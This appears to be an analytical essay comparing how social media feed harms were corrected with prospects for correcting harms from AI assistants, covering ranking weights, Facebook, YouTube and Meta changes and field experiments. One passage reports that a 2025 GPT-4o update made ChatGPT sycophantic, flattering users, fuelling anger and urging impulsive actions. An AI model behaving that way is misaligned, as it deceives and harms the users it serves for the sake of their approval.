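# Whether Social Media's Correction Record Predicts Correction of Harms from AI Assistants

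## Feeds, assistants and the argument from one to the other

A social media feed is the stream of posts people see when they open an app such as Facebook, X, TikTok or YouTube. Most large platforms order it by engagement ranking, which puts first the posts each person will probably click, like, answer or watch for longest. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose conversational product built on a language model. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, use the same technology.

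No company can directly measure whether a feed or an assistant is good for the person using it, so companies measure a proxy, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings. Ranking feeds by engagement brought harms such as anger and compulsive use, and over two decades users, employees, journalists, researchers, regulators and courts pressed the platforms to change some of what they did. Social media's correction record consists of which harms the platforms corrected, who forced the changes, how fast they came and how long they lasted. Some people take that record as a reason to expect that the same pressures will correct AI assistants, while others take it as a warning.

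### How a feed ranks posts

Ranking starts from a prediction about one person and one post. A company may care about advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps civic life, but none of these goals determines which post a program should show next. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that this difficulty makes engagement appealing. The program can record a user's immediate reaction to every post, or the lack of one. Platforms therefore use engagement as a proxy for their larger goals, and their developers know that it is only a proxy.

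X, the former Twitter, released its current ranking code in August 2026, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code, follows a single request through it. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each one, a model estimates about sixty things that this viewer might do on seeing it: like it, reply, copy the link, block the author, report the post, look at it for so many seconds. A further step multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

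score = (weight₁ × chance₁) + (weight₂ × chance₂) + …

The system then adjusts the scores, for example by taking a quarter off those of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. It sorts the posts, keeps the top 50 and shows 35 of them. Twitter's earlier formula had the same form, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* described it as the first that any major platform had published.

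In the 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link about 20, as Social Media Today also reported. A complaint to the moderators has a weight of −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of the action, not by a count of past actions. Rare actions get large weights partly because their predicted chances are so small.

Suppose the system is choosing between a stranger's post sneering at the viewer's political party and a friend's post about moving house. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's base weights.

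| Action | Weight | Sneer: chance | Sneer: points | Friend: chance | Friend: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Reply | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Score | | | 0.35 | | 0.19 |

The sneer scores higher than the friend's post, even after the discount for strangers lowers its score to 0.26. The viewer is ten times as likely to like the friend's post, but the sneer's six percent chance of an angry reply outweighs that. If asked in the evening which post had been worth the time, the viewer might well name the friend's, but the formula has no term for that answer. It does weight complaints heavily. A predicted chance of just 0.1 percent that the viewer reports the sneer would subtract 0.23 from its score and drop it below the friend's post. The formula's blind spot is therefore posts that make people angry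 enough to argue but not to complain.

Research on real users finds a similar gap. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues followed 17 Android users for a week, captured their screens every five seconds and asked them at the end of each day which sessions they regretted. They regretted algorithmically recommended posts and comments most. The sample is small, but the result fits with a larger experiment on Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with a chronological timeline. The engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers still rated those tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06. Engagement is therefore a flawed proxy but not a worthless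 one, because it selects posts that people like slightly better but that also increase hostility.

Proxies enter in other places besides the formula. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop of platform employees and academics, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels. The lowest consists of the terms of the ranking formula. At the second, engineers decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test, typically for a week or two, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. At the third, teams have goals for the next six to twelve months, which they check against a group of users who never received the new features. At the fourth, the company as a whole watches figures such as revenue and daily users.

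A test can give opposite results depending on how long it runs. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms, including those that held back clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than everyone else on most measures, but after two years they were less active. In an ordinary launch test, the extra clickbait would probably have looked like an improvement.

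### How companies tune an assistant

An assistant writes a new answer each time, so its makers have no finished answers to sort. They have to shape what the model tends to write before anyone asks it anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. In the supervised stage, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models.

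The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process scores them using reward signals, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. Some concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and one concerns whether users like it. Before release, staff run fixed test sets and safety checks, and experienced employees talk to the model for a while. Finally, the company runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

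User approval can therefore influence a model twice, first as a reward signal in training and then as a test of the finished model. Both happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users who tried it in the A/B test liked it, but the test was poorly suited to exposing the problem because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured user approval.

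A feed's score and an assistant's training thus both combine imperfect measures using weights that people choose. X keeps its weights in a configuration file, where an engineer can edit one, but a reward signal's influence spreads through the whole model, and OpenAI removed it by restoring an earlier model.

### Optimization and correction

Both products have an optimization loop, in which user behavior or ratings change the product, which then changes user behavior. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study, published in August 2026, in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values. Replies seem to drive much of this. They made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, according to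 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the ranking appeared to give them outsized influence. People reply to a post that offends them, the system counts the reply as interest, and it shows them more such posts. The study was observational, so it supports this account of the loop without proving it.

Corrective feedback is a separate cycle with four steps: someone notices a harm, traces it to the product, decides to act, and repairs it. X also provides an example of this cycle. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post on the platform quoted by 404 Media that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of the same. He named the part of the system that predicts replies as the largest cause. In July 2026 the company raised the weight on replies to friends' posts, which Bier credited with cutting ragebait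 by an order of magnitude. He called the change a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds a bonus of 15 to the base weight of 5, which is a fourfold increase. With a weight of 20 instead of 5, the score of the friend's post in the table rises to 0.34, ahead of the discounted sneer at 0.26. Epstein's team had collected its data in the fall of 2024, so the pattern had lasted for most of two years when X made the change.

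OpenAI went through the same cycle in days. It finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and had noticed the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version. It traced the cause last, and only tentatively, which suggests that a company can repair a product before it fully understands the fault if it still has an older version to restore. OpenAI could have taken the first step of corrective feedback, noticing the problem, before the launch, when some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. It went ahead because the A/B results, the measurements used in the optimization loop, were good.

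A repair counts as correction only if it lasts and reduces a harm caused by pursuing a proxy. Corrections also differ in depth. OpenAI's Sunday-night instructions treated a symptom. X's new reply weight changed the proxy itself, though it counts as correction only if it stays in place. A law or court order can go further by imposing an outside limit that the company must obey even when its metrics fall.

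### The premises

The hopeful argument from feeds to assistants has three premises.

1. Users, staff, journalists, researchers, regulators and courts substantially corrected the harms of feeds.
2. AI assistants share the features that made this correction work.
3. Correction arrives before entrenchment, the state in which a product's harmful features are known but too costly, unpopular or politically difficult to change.

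If all three hold, the same pressures will correct the harms of assistants.

The argument needs all three premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, and thought them independent, would have only a 34 percent chance of a sound argument (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This figure measures how strongly the precedent supports the conclusion, not the overall chance that harms from assistants get corrected, since they could be corrected in some way that was never tried with social media.

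Premise 1 is a claim about the past, and people who know the history well disagree about it. Carozza and Nossel (2025), members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, offer support for both optimistic and pessimistic views in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. They credit scandals with forcing companies to take safety more seriously, and point to more accurate automated removal of harmful posts and to European rules that make platforms explain their recommendations. But they also call the containment of social media's harms "at best, a work in progress".

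Premise 2 is a causal claim, so supporting it requires knowing why correction worked where it did, as well as how feeds and assistants resemble each other. One possible reason is commercial self-interest. Cunningham and colleagues found wide agreement among platform staff that showing people better content often keeps more of them in the long run, as the Facebook experiment suggests, and an assistant that wears its users out might lose them in the same way. But participants in the same workshop concluded that ranking changes seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Self-interest can correct harms that drive customers away, but someone outside the company needs to notice harms that leave customers unhappy and still subscribed, or that fall on people who never use the product.

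The dispute over premise 3 is about timing. A correction that would have worked in an assistant's second year may no longer be possible once hundreds of millions of people have arranged their work and private lives around the assistant.

Pessimists draw on the same history. They argue that feeds were corrected late and only partially, that whatever delayed correction is present again with assistants, in some respects more strongly, and that assistants will therefore fare worse. Showing that premise 1 is false removes one reason for hope, but it doesn't show that assistants will go uncorrected. A pessimist still has to identify the obstacles that held back the correction of feeds and argue that they apply to assistants too.

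### Who draws which lesson

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an early 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders list five attributes through which social media harmed society and which they also find in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Advertising led platforms to put engagement above everything else. They argue that it could do more damage in a chatbot, since users can scroll past a sponsored search result but can hardly tell whether an assistant recommends a product because it is good or because its maker paid. Advertisers also want information about the people they reach, and an assistant that acts as a confidant collects more of it than a feed. Dominant firms have the money to block laws that would restrain them.

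Lock-in bears most directly on correction, because the harder it is for customers to leave, the worse a company can treat them. But social media and assistants are less alike in this respect than the essay suggests. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there and would all have to move together, whereas someone who uses an assistant can leave alone. That user may still hesitate because the assistant has accumulated knowledge of their life or because they are attached to it. Data portability rules, which Schneier and Sanders themselves recommend, would reduce at least the first obstacle. The comparison is weaker still for virality, because private conversations with an assistant don't go viral, and most of what the essay says under that heading concerns AI-written posts spreading on social networks, which is a problem of feeds.

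Even so, Schneier and Sanders insist that it is not too late for AI. They think the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated, and their proposals for AI range from antitrust enforcement and limits on advertising to publicly built AI. The essay is better read as an argument against waiting for correction than as a forecast that it won't happen.

Appel is more confident that the comparison holds. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (December 2024), Appel compares 21 features of the two technologies and finds that they match on 12, including personalization, recording of what users do, and opaque algorithms. Appel concludes that, for regulation, the remaining differences are mostly ones of degree, and recommends tools that social media companies and their regulators have already tried, such as audits, access for researchers and oversight boards.

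Several of the nine features that differ make it harder for outsiders to notice a harm, and the other three steps depend on noticing. An assistant does not connect its users to one another, and it usually gives a single answer to a single person. Its makers moderate its answers before it gives them, mostly out of sight, whereas a removed post or a banned account leaves a visible gap. Appel's subject is content moderation and what regulators could borrow, so this is no objection to the recommendations, but a reader can accept the table and still doubt premise 2.

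In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) draw a more limited conclusion from the analogy. They describe five stages of an optimization loop that feeds and assistants share: observing the user, drawing inferences, personalizing what is presented, influencing the user and updating on the response. A feed observes clicks and viewing time, while an assistant observes requests, corrections and personal disclosures. A feed personalizes by choosing among existing posts, while an assistant can reword its argument to meet an objection the user has just raised. Li and colleagues suspect that this makes the loop tighter, but they call that a hypothesis about design, not a measured difference in effect. They use social media to identify mechanisms to investigate, including those behind gradual harms that nobody sees in any single answer, and not as evidence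 that assistants do equal damage.

The same restraint makes sense for correction. If similar mechanisms do not prove similar harms, they do not prove similar repairs either.

### Arguing from one precedent

A single case can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens, and the conclusion depends heavily on which case is chosen. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar quoted in UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*, compares AI with the car, which first appeared in the late 1800s. As late as 1930, only 15 American states required drivers to pass an exam. Someone reasoning from cars would expect correction to take several decades. The logic of analogy alone gives no reason to start from feeds instead of cars, but feeds are more similar to assistants, since both rely on proxies and are constantly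 tested on users.

Social media could be counted as many cases, since it spans several platforms, dozens of harms and laws in many countries. That helps somewhat, because it allows comparison between the harms that people corrected quickly and the ones they did not. But the cases are far from independent. A handful of companies, mostly American and mostly funded by advertising, account for a large share of them, and a scandal at one changed what the others did.

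People also dispute the outcome, and more facts alone may not settle it. Two people can agree on every change Facebook made and still disagree about whether those changes amount to substantial correction, because they have different standards or different guesses about what feeds would look like today if nobody had objected.

Experience with social media may also have changed how people respond to AI. Social media caught legislators, parents and journalists unprepared, and the same people are now watching AI. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on years of platform safety work, some of it at TikTok, to argue that AI companies could learn the lessons of decades in a much shorter time. Lawmakers seem to be reacting faster. UC Davis notes that California's governor signed a law in October 2025 requiring companies that offer AI chatbots to monitor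 conversations for thoughts of suicide and take steps to prevent harm. ChatGPT was then less than three years old, whereas Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect that December, more than twenty years after Facebook went online.

If people have learned in this way, the correction record understates how fast they will respond to assistants. There are two reasons not to take much comfort from this. First, a law passed within a few years can still come after many people have been exposed. Facebook took a decade to reach 1.3 billion active users, while ChatGPT had 800 million after three years. Vykhrest makes the related point that there is less time to change course with AI. Second, companies can learn from the first episode just as their critics can. The governor who signed the California law also vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept companion chatbots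 from children unless the chatbots were incapable of causing harm.

The precedent is still useful, but a single verdict on whether social media was corrected is a poor guide to another product. Particular corrections are a better guide, because one can ask what each depended on. If outsiders caught a harm by reading public posts, that is weak evidence that they could catch one in private conversations with an assistant. Lawsuits by parents over an injury to a particular child may work in almost the same way for assistants, and families have already brought such suits against chatbot companies.

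## How far social feeds were corrected

### Clickbait

Clickbait headlines leave out what an article is about, so that people have to click to find out. Facebook's effort to suppress clickbait is probably the easiest correction in the record, because the company and its users both wanted less of it. Users disliked clickbait, and in Facebook's two-year experiment, people without the clickbait filters ended up less active.

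In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced Facebook's remedy for clickbait. Clickbait drew many clicks, and because the ranking treated clicks as a sign of interest, still more people saw it. But when Facebook surveyed users, 80 percent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article before clicking. The company began to measure how long people stayed away from Facebook after following a link, assuming that anyone who came straight back had found nothing worth reading. It also compared the number of clicks with likes and comments. These measures changed how the ranking estimated interest, since a click that led to some reading now counted for more than one that led straight back to the feed.

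Facebook corrected this fairly quickly. Upworthy, the site best known for such headlines, grew from 5 million readers to 50 million in about a year, according to Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works*. Most of that growth came in 2013, and Facebook's remedy followed in August 2014. Upworthy's traffic had already halved after an earlier feed change in December 2013, but BuzzFeed's held up, so it is hard to say how much of the drop Facebook caused.

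Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, said that the remedy had helped, without giving a figure, but that pages still relied on clickbait. Facebook was getting thousands of complaints a day, according to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016). This time staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by hand and built a system that, like a spam filter, picked out phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere. Facebook ranked sites that kept using those phrases lower in the feed until they stopped. This addressed a symptom, because it penalized a style of wording.

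Fortune (2016) noted that Facebook's new change closely resembled the one from 2014, and listed two adjustments for reading time in between. Bilton (2017) reported another round of changes in May 2017. CJR's *Fake news, clickbait still doing well after Facebook algorithm change* (2018) reported that the media-monitoring firm NewsWhip still found clickbait doing well in March 2018. So even where nobody inside the company wanted the harm to continue, Facebook could limit it only by making new changes every year or so.

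### "Meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's overhaul of January 2018 began as a correction too. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with friends, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. A Shorenstein Center paper quotes the announcement in which Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, warned publishers that they might lose reach. Facebook also had a motive it publicized less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on internal documents to report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

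Facebook called the new proxy "meaningful social interactions". It gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment or reshare thirty. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before this adjustment, four substantial comments in a quarrel earned 120 points, more than a hundred likes did.

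Some of what Facebook hoped for happened. Time on the platform fell, comments declined more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in surveys that summer many said their feeds had got worse. In the fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. By April 2019 Facebook's researchers were hearing similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm.

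These witnesses had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in half a year, and a political party may be glad of an excuse for its own nastiness. Facebook's data scientists had no such interest, but they reached a similar conclusion from the company's data. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were far too common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favored.

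The repair was slow and partial. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Colleagues later focused on a term in the formula that raised a post's score if people further down the chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this term for posts about health and civic affairs reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020, nearly two years after the first bad surveys. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was open to testing but would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the proxy it was meant to repair. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests to put less emphasis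 on predicted comments and shares for political posts in general.

Facebook had been much more willing to accept losses that fell on others. The publisher LittleThings shut down after the 2018 change cut its organic reach by 75 percent, according to Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook*.

Public scandal didn't reliably help either. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), Eli Pariser, who had discussed polarization with Facebook officials, recalled a period of sincere soul-searching after the 2016 election. He said it began to fade after the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica broke in March 2018. This is one outsider's impression, but it casts some doubt on Carozza and Nossel's view that scandals made companies take safety more seriously.

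The episode is also hard to grade. Facebook's January 2018 change replaced the proxy, which should be a deeper repair than patching a symptom, but it fails as correction because the new proxy did harm of its own. Facebook's staff understood by 2019 that rewarding comments also rewards quarrels, but X was still adjusting the weight it gives replies for the same reason in July 2026.

### The angry emoji

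Internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, The Washington Post) give an unusually complete history of one small part of Facebook's formula. In 2017 the company began counting each of its new emoji reactions, including "love", "haha" and "angry", as five likes. An employee soon warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That summer, colleagues proposed counting several of the reactions as one like or as nothing, but managers dropped the idea at the last minute because they were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another. Someone raised the idea again later, but Facebook still did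 not adopt it.

By 2020 researchers had also found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes. In September, about three years after the first warning, it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Company data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. The documents as reported don't give the size of these improvements. Still, changing the proxy reduced a harm without any loss the company could detect. A spokeswoman confirmed in October 2021 that the weight of "angry" was still zero.

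Critics thought the Post had made too much of it. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all the new emojis had carried the same extra weight, so Facebook had never singled out anger for promotion. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The figures partly support the critics. In a typical week users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. If each emoji counted for five points and each "like" for one, "angry" would contribute about 2 billion points, "love" 55 billion and "like" 63 billion. "Angry" would therefore account for less than 2 percent of the points from all three.

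But feeds rank individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on particular ones. A post that enraged a thousand people got the same lift as one that a thousand people loved, and it was much more likely to be false or abusive. Outsiders had also noticed the pattern. Nieman Lab (2021) recalled a 2019 report that found "angry" dominated the reactions on many pages after the 2018 change. The critics are right about Facebook's intentions and the total volume, but their objection doesn't undermine the finding about what users saw once Facebook removed the weight.

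The same documents show how a patch can fail unnoticed. Facebook usually handled a suspect post by cutting its score, often by half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so halving them left them at the top of the feed. The weight on live video went as high as 600 until Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. The cap was part of a set of emergency measures that Facebook had used before and then undone.

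### YouTube

YouTube ranked videos largely by clicks until 2012, when it switched to watch time because clicks had favored misleading titles and thumbnails. But people can spend an evening on videos they don't much value, so YouTube began asking samples of viewers to rate what they had watched from one to five stars, and counted only time on videos rated four or five as "valued" watch time. Few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. These changes addressed the right problem by giving YouTube a different proxy for what viewers value. Their effect is hard to judge because how much the predicted ratings count relative to plain watch time is not public.

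YouTube made its best-known correction under outside pressure. During 2018 a former engineer, along with journalists and academics, warned that recommendations were leading viewers toward conspiracy theories. In January 2019 the company said it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and less harmful misinformation, such as claims that the earth is flat. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. YouTube acted about a year after the prominent warnings, which is quick by the standards of this record. But it only added a classifier to hold certain videos back, and kept the goals that had favored them. YouTube also defined the category, ran the classifier and measured the result itself.

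Later research raised doubts about the original warning. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, reviews studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many went looking for them. One of the best known of these studies, by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, used data from 2020, after YouTube had made its change, so the finding does not show whether recommendations had never mattered much or had stopped mattering.

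### Meta takes politics out and puts it back

In February 2021, a month after the Capitol riot, Facebook announced that it would show people less news and political content. Users had said in surveys that they wanted less politics, and critics had blamed the platform for its part in the protests over the election result. The company expanded its tests of the change in stages and applied the policy worldwide by July 2022.

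Outside researchers measured this change. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), Talaga, Wertz and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations, with 7.9 billion reactions to them, from January 2016 to February 2025. Reactions to news fell by about 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, although the outlets had not cut back on posting. Over the same period, reactions rose on 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, so a general loss of interest in Facebook is unlikely to explain the drop. Reactions are an indirect measure of how many people see a post, and the study was not a randomized experiment, but the steepest drops came close to the dates on which Meta, Facebook's parent company, extended the policy.

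Meta's correction was blunt. Low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions around elections and lost the most, leaving outlets of every quality with about the same low level of reactions. Meta had reduced angry political content partly by hiding accurate reporting. This mostly addressed a symptom, although the adjustment to predicted comments and shares did change the proxy for political posts.

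On January 7, 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta stopped demoting political content, relaxed its moderation rules and ended its fact-checking program in the United States. Average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193. Talaga and colleagues found the increase only among outlets of low and medium quality. Their data end five weeks after the announcement and include the inauguration, so some of the increase may reflect the news itself rather than Meta's changes. They also estimate that the upturn began in December, though the margin of error extends past the date of the announcement.

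The policy lasted just under four years. The company had adopted it voluntarily and could end it the same way once the political climate shifted, without a finding that the policy had failed or a revolt by users.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Ranking weights and reaction counts show how platforms changed the feed. Researchers have to change the feed for some users and not others to measure its effects on people.

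Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten top-ranked tweets and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each one. The two sets differed most on politics. Political tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations, and users wanted them less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

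The researchers then re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. Anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the reader's own party became rarer, while attacks on the opposing party did not. The simulation is rough, with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, but it suggests that asking people what they want, as YouTube does, introduces its own bias.

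A larger experiment on Meta's platforms found no change in political attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how consenting Facebook and Instagram users were moved to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their polarization and political knowledge did not change measurably. In Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Andrew Guess explained that related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources did not change attitudes either.

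Two features of the experiment's design limit what we can conclude from it. The ordinary Facebook feed of late 2020 was already partly corrected, since the company had cut the angry emoji's weight in ranking to zero in September and changed the feed again in November to favor better news sources. The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds, so publishers and politicians kept writing for engagement ranking. If the main damage came from parties like the Polish one turning negative, no experiment of this kind could detect it.

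Later experiments targeted particular content instead of the whole ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that rearranged X's feed as people read it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. These made up about a tenth of what participants saw. In the summer of 2024, participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that moved posts down and 529 were in the one that added them. Each experiment had its own control group.

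Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate the size of each shift with about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the effects point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. The researchers detected no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes.

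That left open whether the effect lasts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people. They tested five alternative rankings. The first moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, the second did the same and also moved insults and outrage down, and the third inserted news from credible sources. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and the fifth replaced some with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

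Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. So a better ranking produces a small improvement that lasts while the ranking is in use, with almost no loss of engagement. Nobody has tested whether the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, but Stray and colleagues plausibly expect it would be, because creators would adapt and the ranking would reach phones, which the extension couldn't.

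A well-meant change can also backfire. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers it was late, and for about a week the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

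They attribute the increase to the optimization loop. The system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, and because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on their interest. When the campaign showed them a clip, they watched it, and the system went on to recommend more games, anime, sports and celebrity entertainment. The campaign boosted at most one clip per person, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. Random assignment makes the increase itself hard to dispute. The mechanism is less certain, since a clip of a popular actor might also work as an advertisement for similar videos, but changes in what the system recommended after the campaign favor the explanation that it learned from people's responses. The platform had tried to fix a symptom while still optimizing for engagement, and its ranking system used the responses to the boosted clips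 as new data on how to engage people.

### Were the harms overstated?

If months on a chronological feed leave people's politics unchanged, perhaps feeds did less damage than critics believed and there was less to correct. Facebook made a similar argument to Hagey and Horwitz when its spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The doubts about YouTube's recommendations support the objection, and so do the modest effects on polarization in the more favorable experiments.

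The objection largely succeeds against the claim that ranking alone polarized the United States. It is much weaker against the narrower claims in this record: that Facebook's formula spread misinformation, that publishers and parties changed what they wrote to suit it, and that X's ranking promotes posts that make readers angrier. These claims are about content and immediate reactions, so the null results on attitudes do not refute them.

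The objection also does little to help anyone who relies on premise 1. If the harms were small, platforms took two or three years and some internal fights to repair them, even though doing so meant little or no loss to themselves. That record would be a poor guide to how they would handle large harms.

### Companies grading themselves

Most of the evidence that a correction worked comes from the company that made it. Facebook reported that its clickbait update helped, YouTube reported the 70 percent fall, and Facebook's data scientists reported the good results of removing the angry emoji. Companies have reasons to make themselves look good in public. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes", when each one actually counted five times as much as a like.

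Internal documents deserve more trust than announcements, because employees wrote them to persuade colleagues and many were unflattering. But the Facebook documents disclosed in 2021 probably underrepresent successful repairs that nobody argued about, because Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed them, and the reporters who read them had reason to select what looked bad. Companies have occasionally published awkward findings themselves. Twitter's staff and outside academics put about 2 million users on a chronological feed and found that the normal ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

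Independent checks exist, but they cover different changes from the self-reported successes. The clearest outside measurement of a Facebook change is of the demotion of news, which showed up in public reaction counts. Outsiders can't similarly check whether the angry emoji still has a weight of zero, because Facebook doesn't publish its weights. The direction of the self-reported improvements is therefore believable, but their size is unverified, and whether they are still in place is mostly unknown.

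### What "partly tamed" can mean

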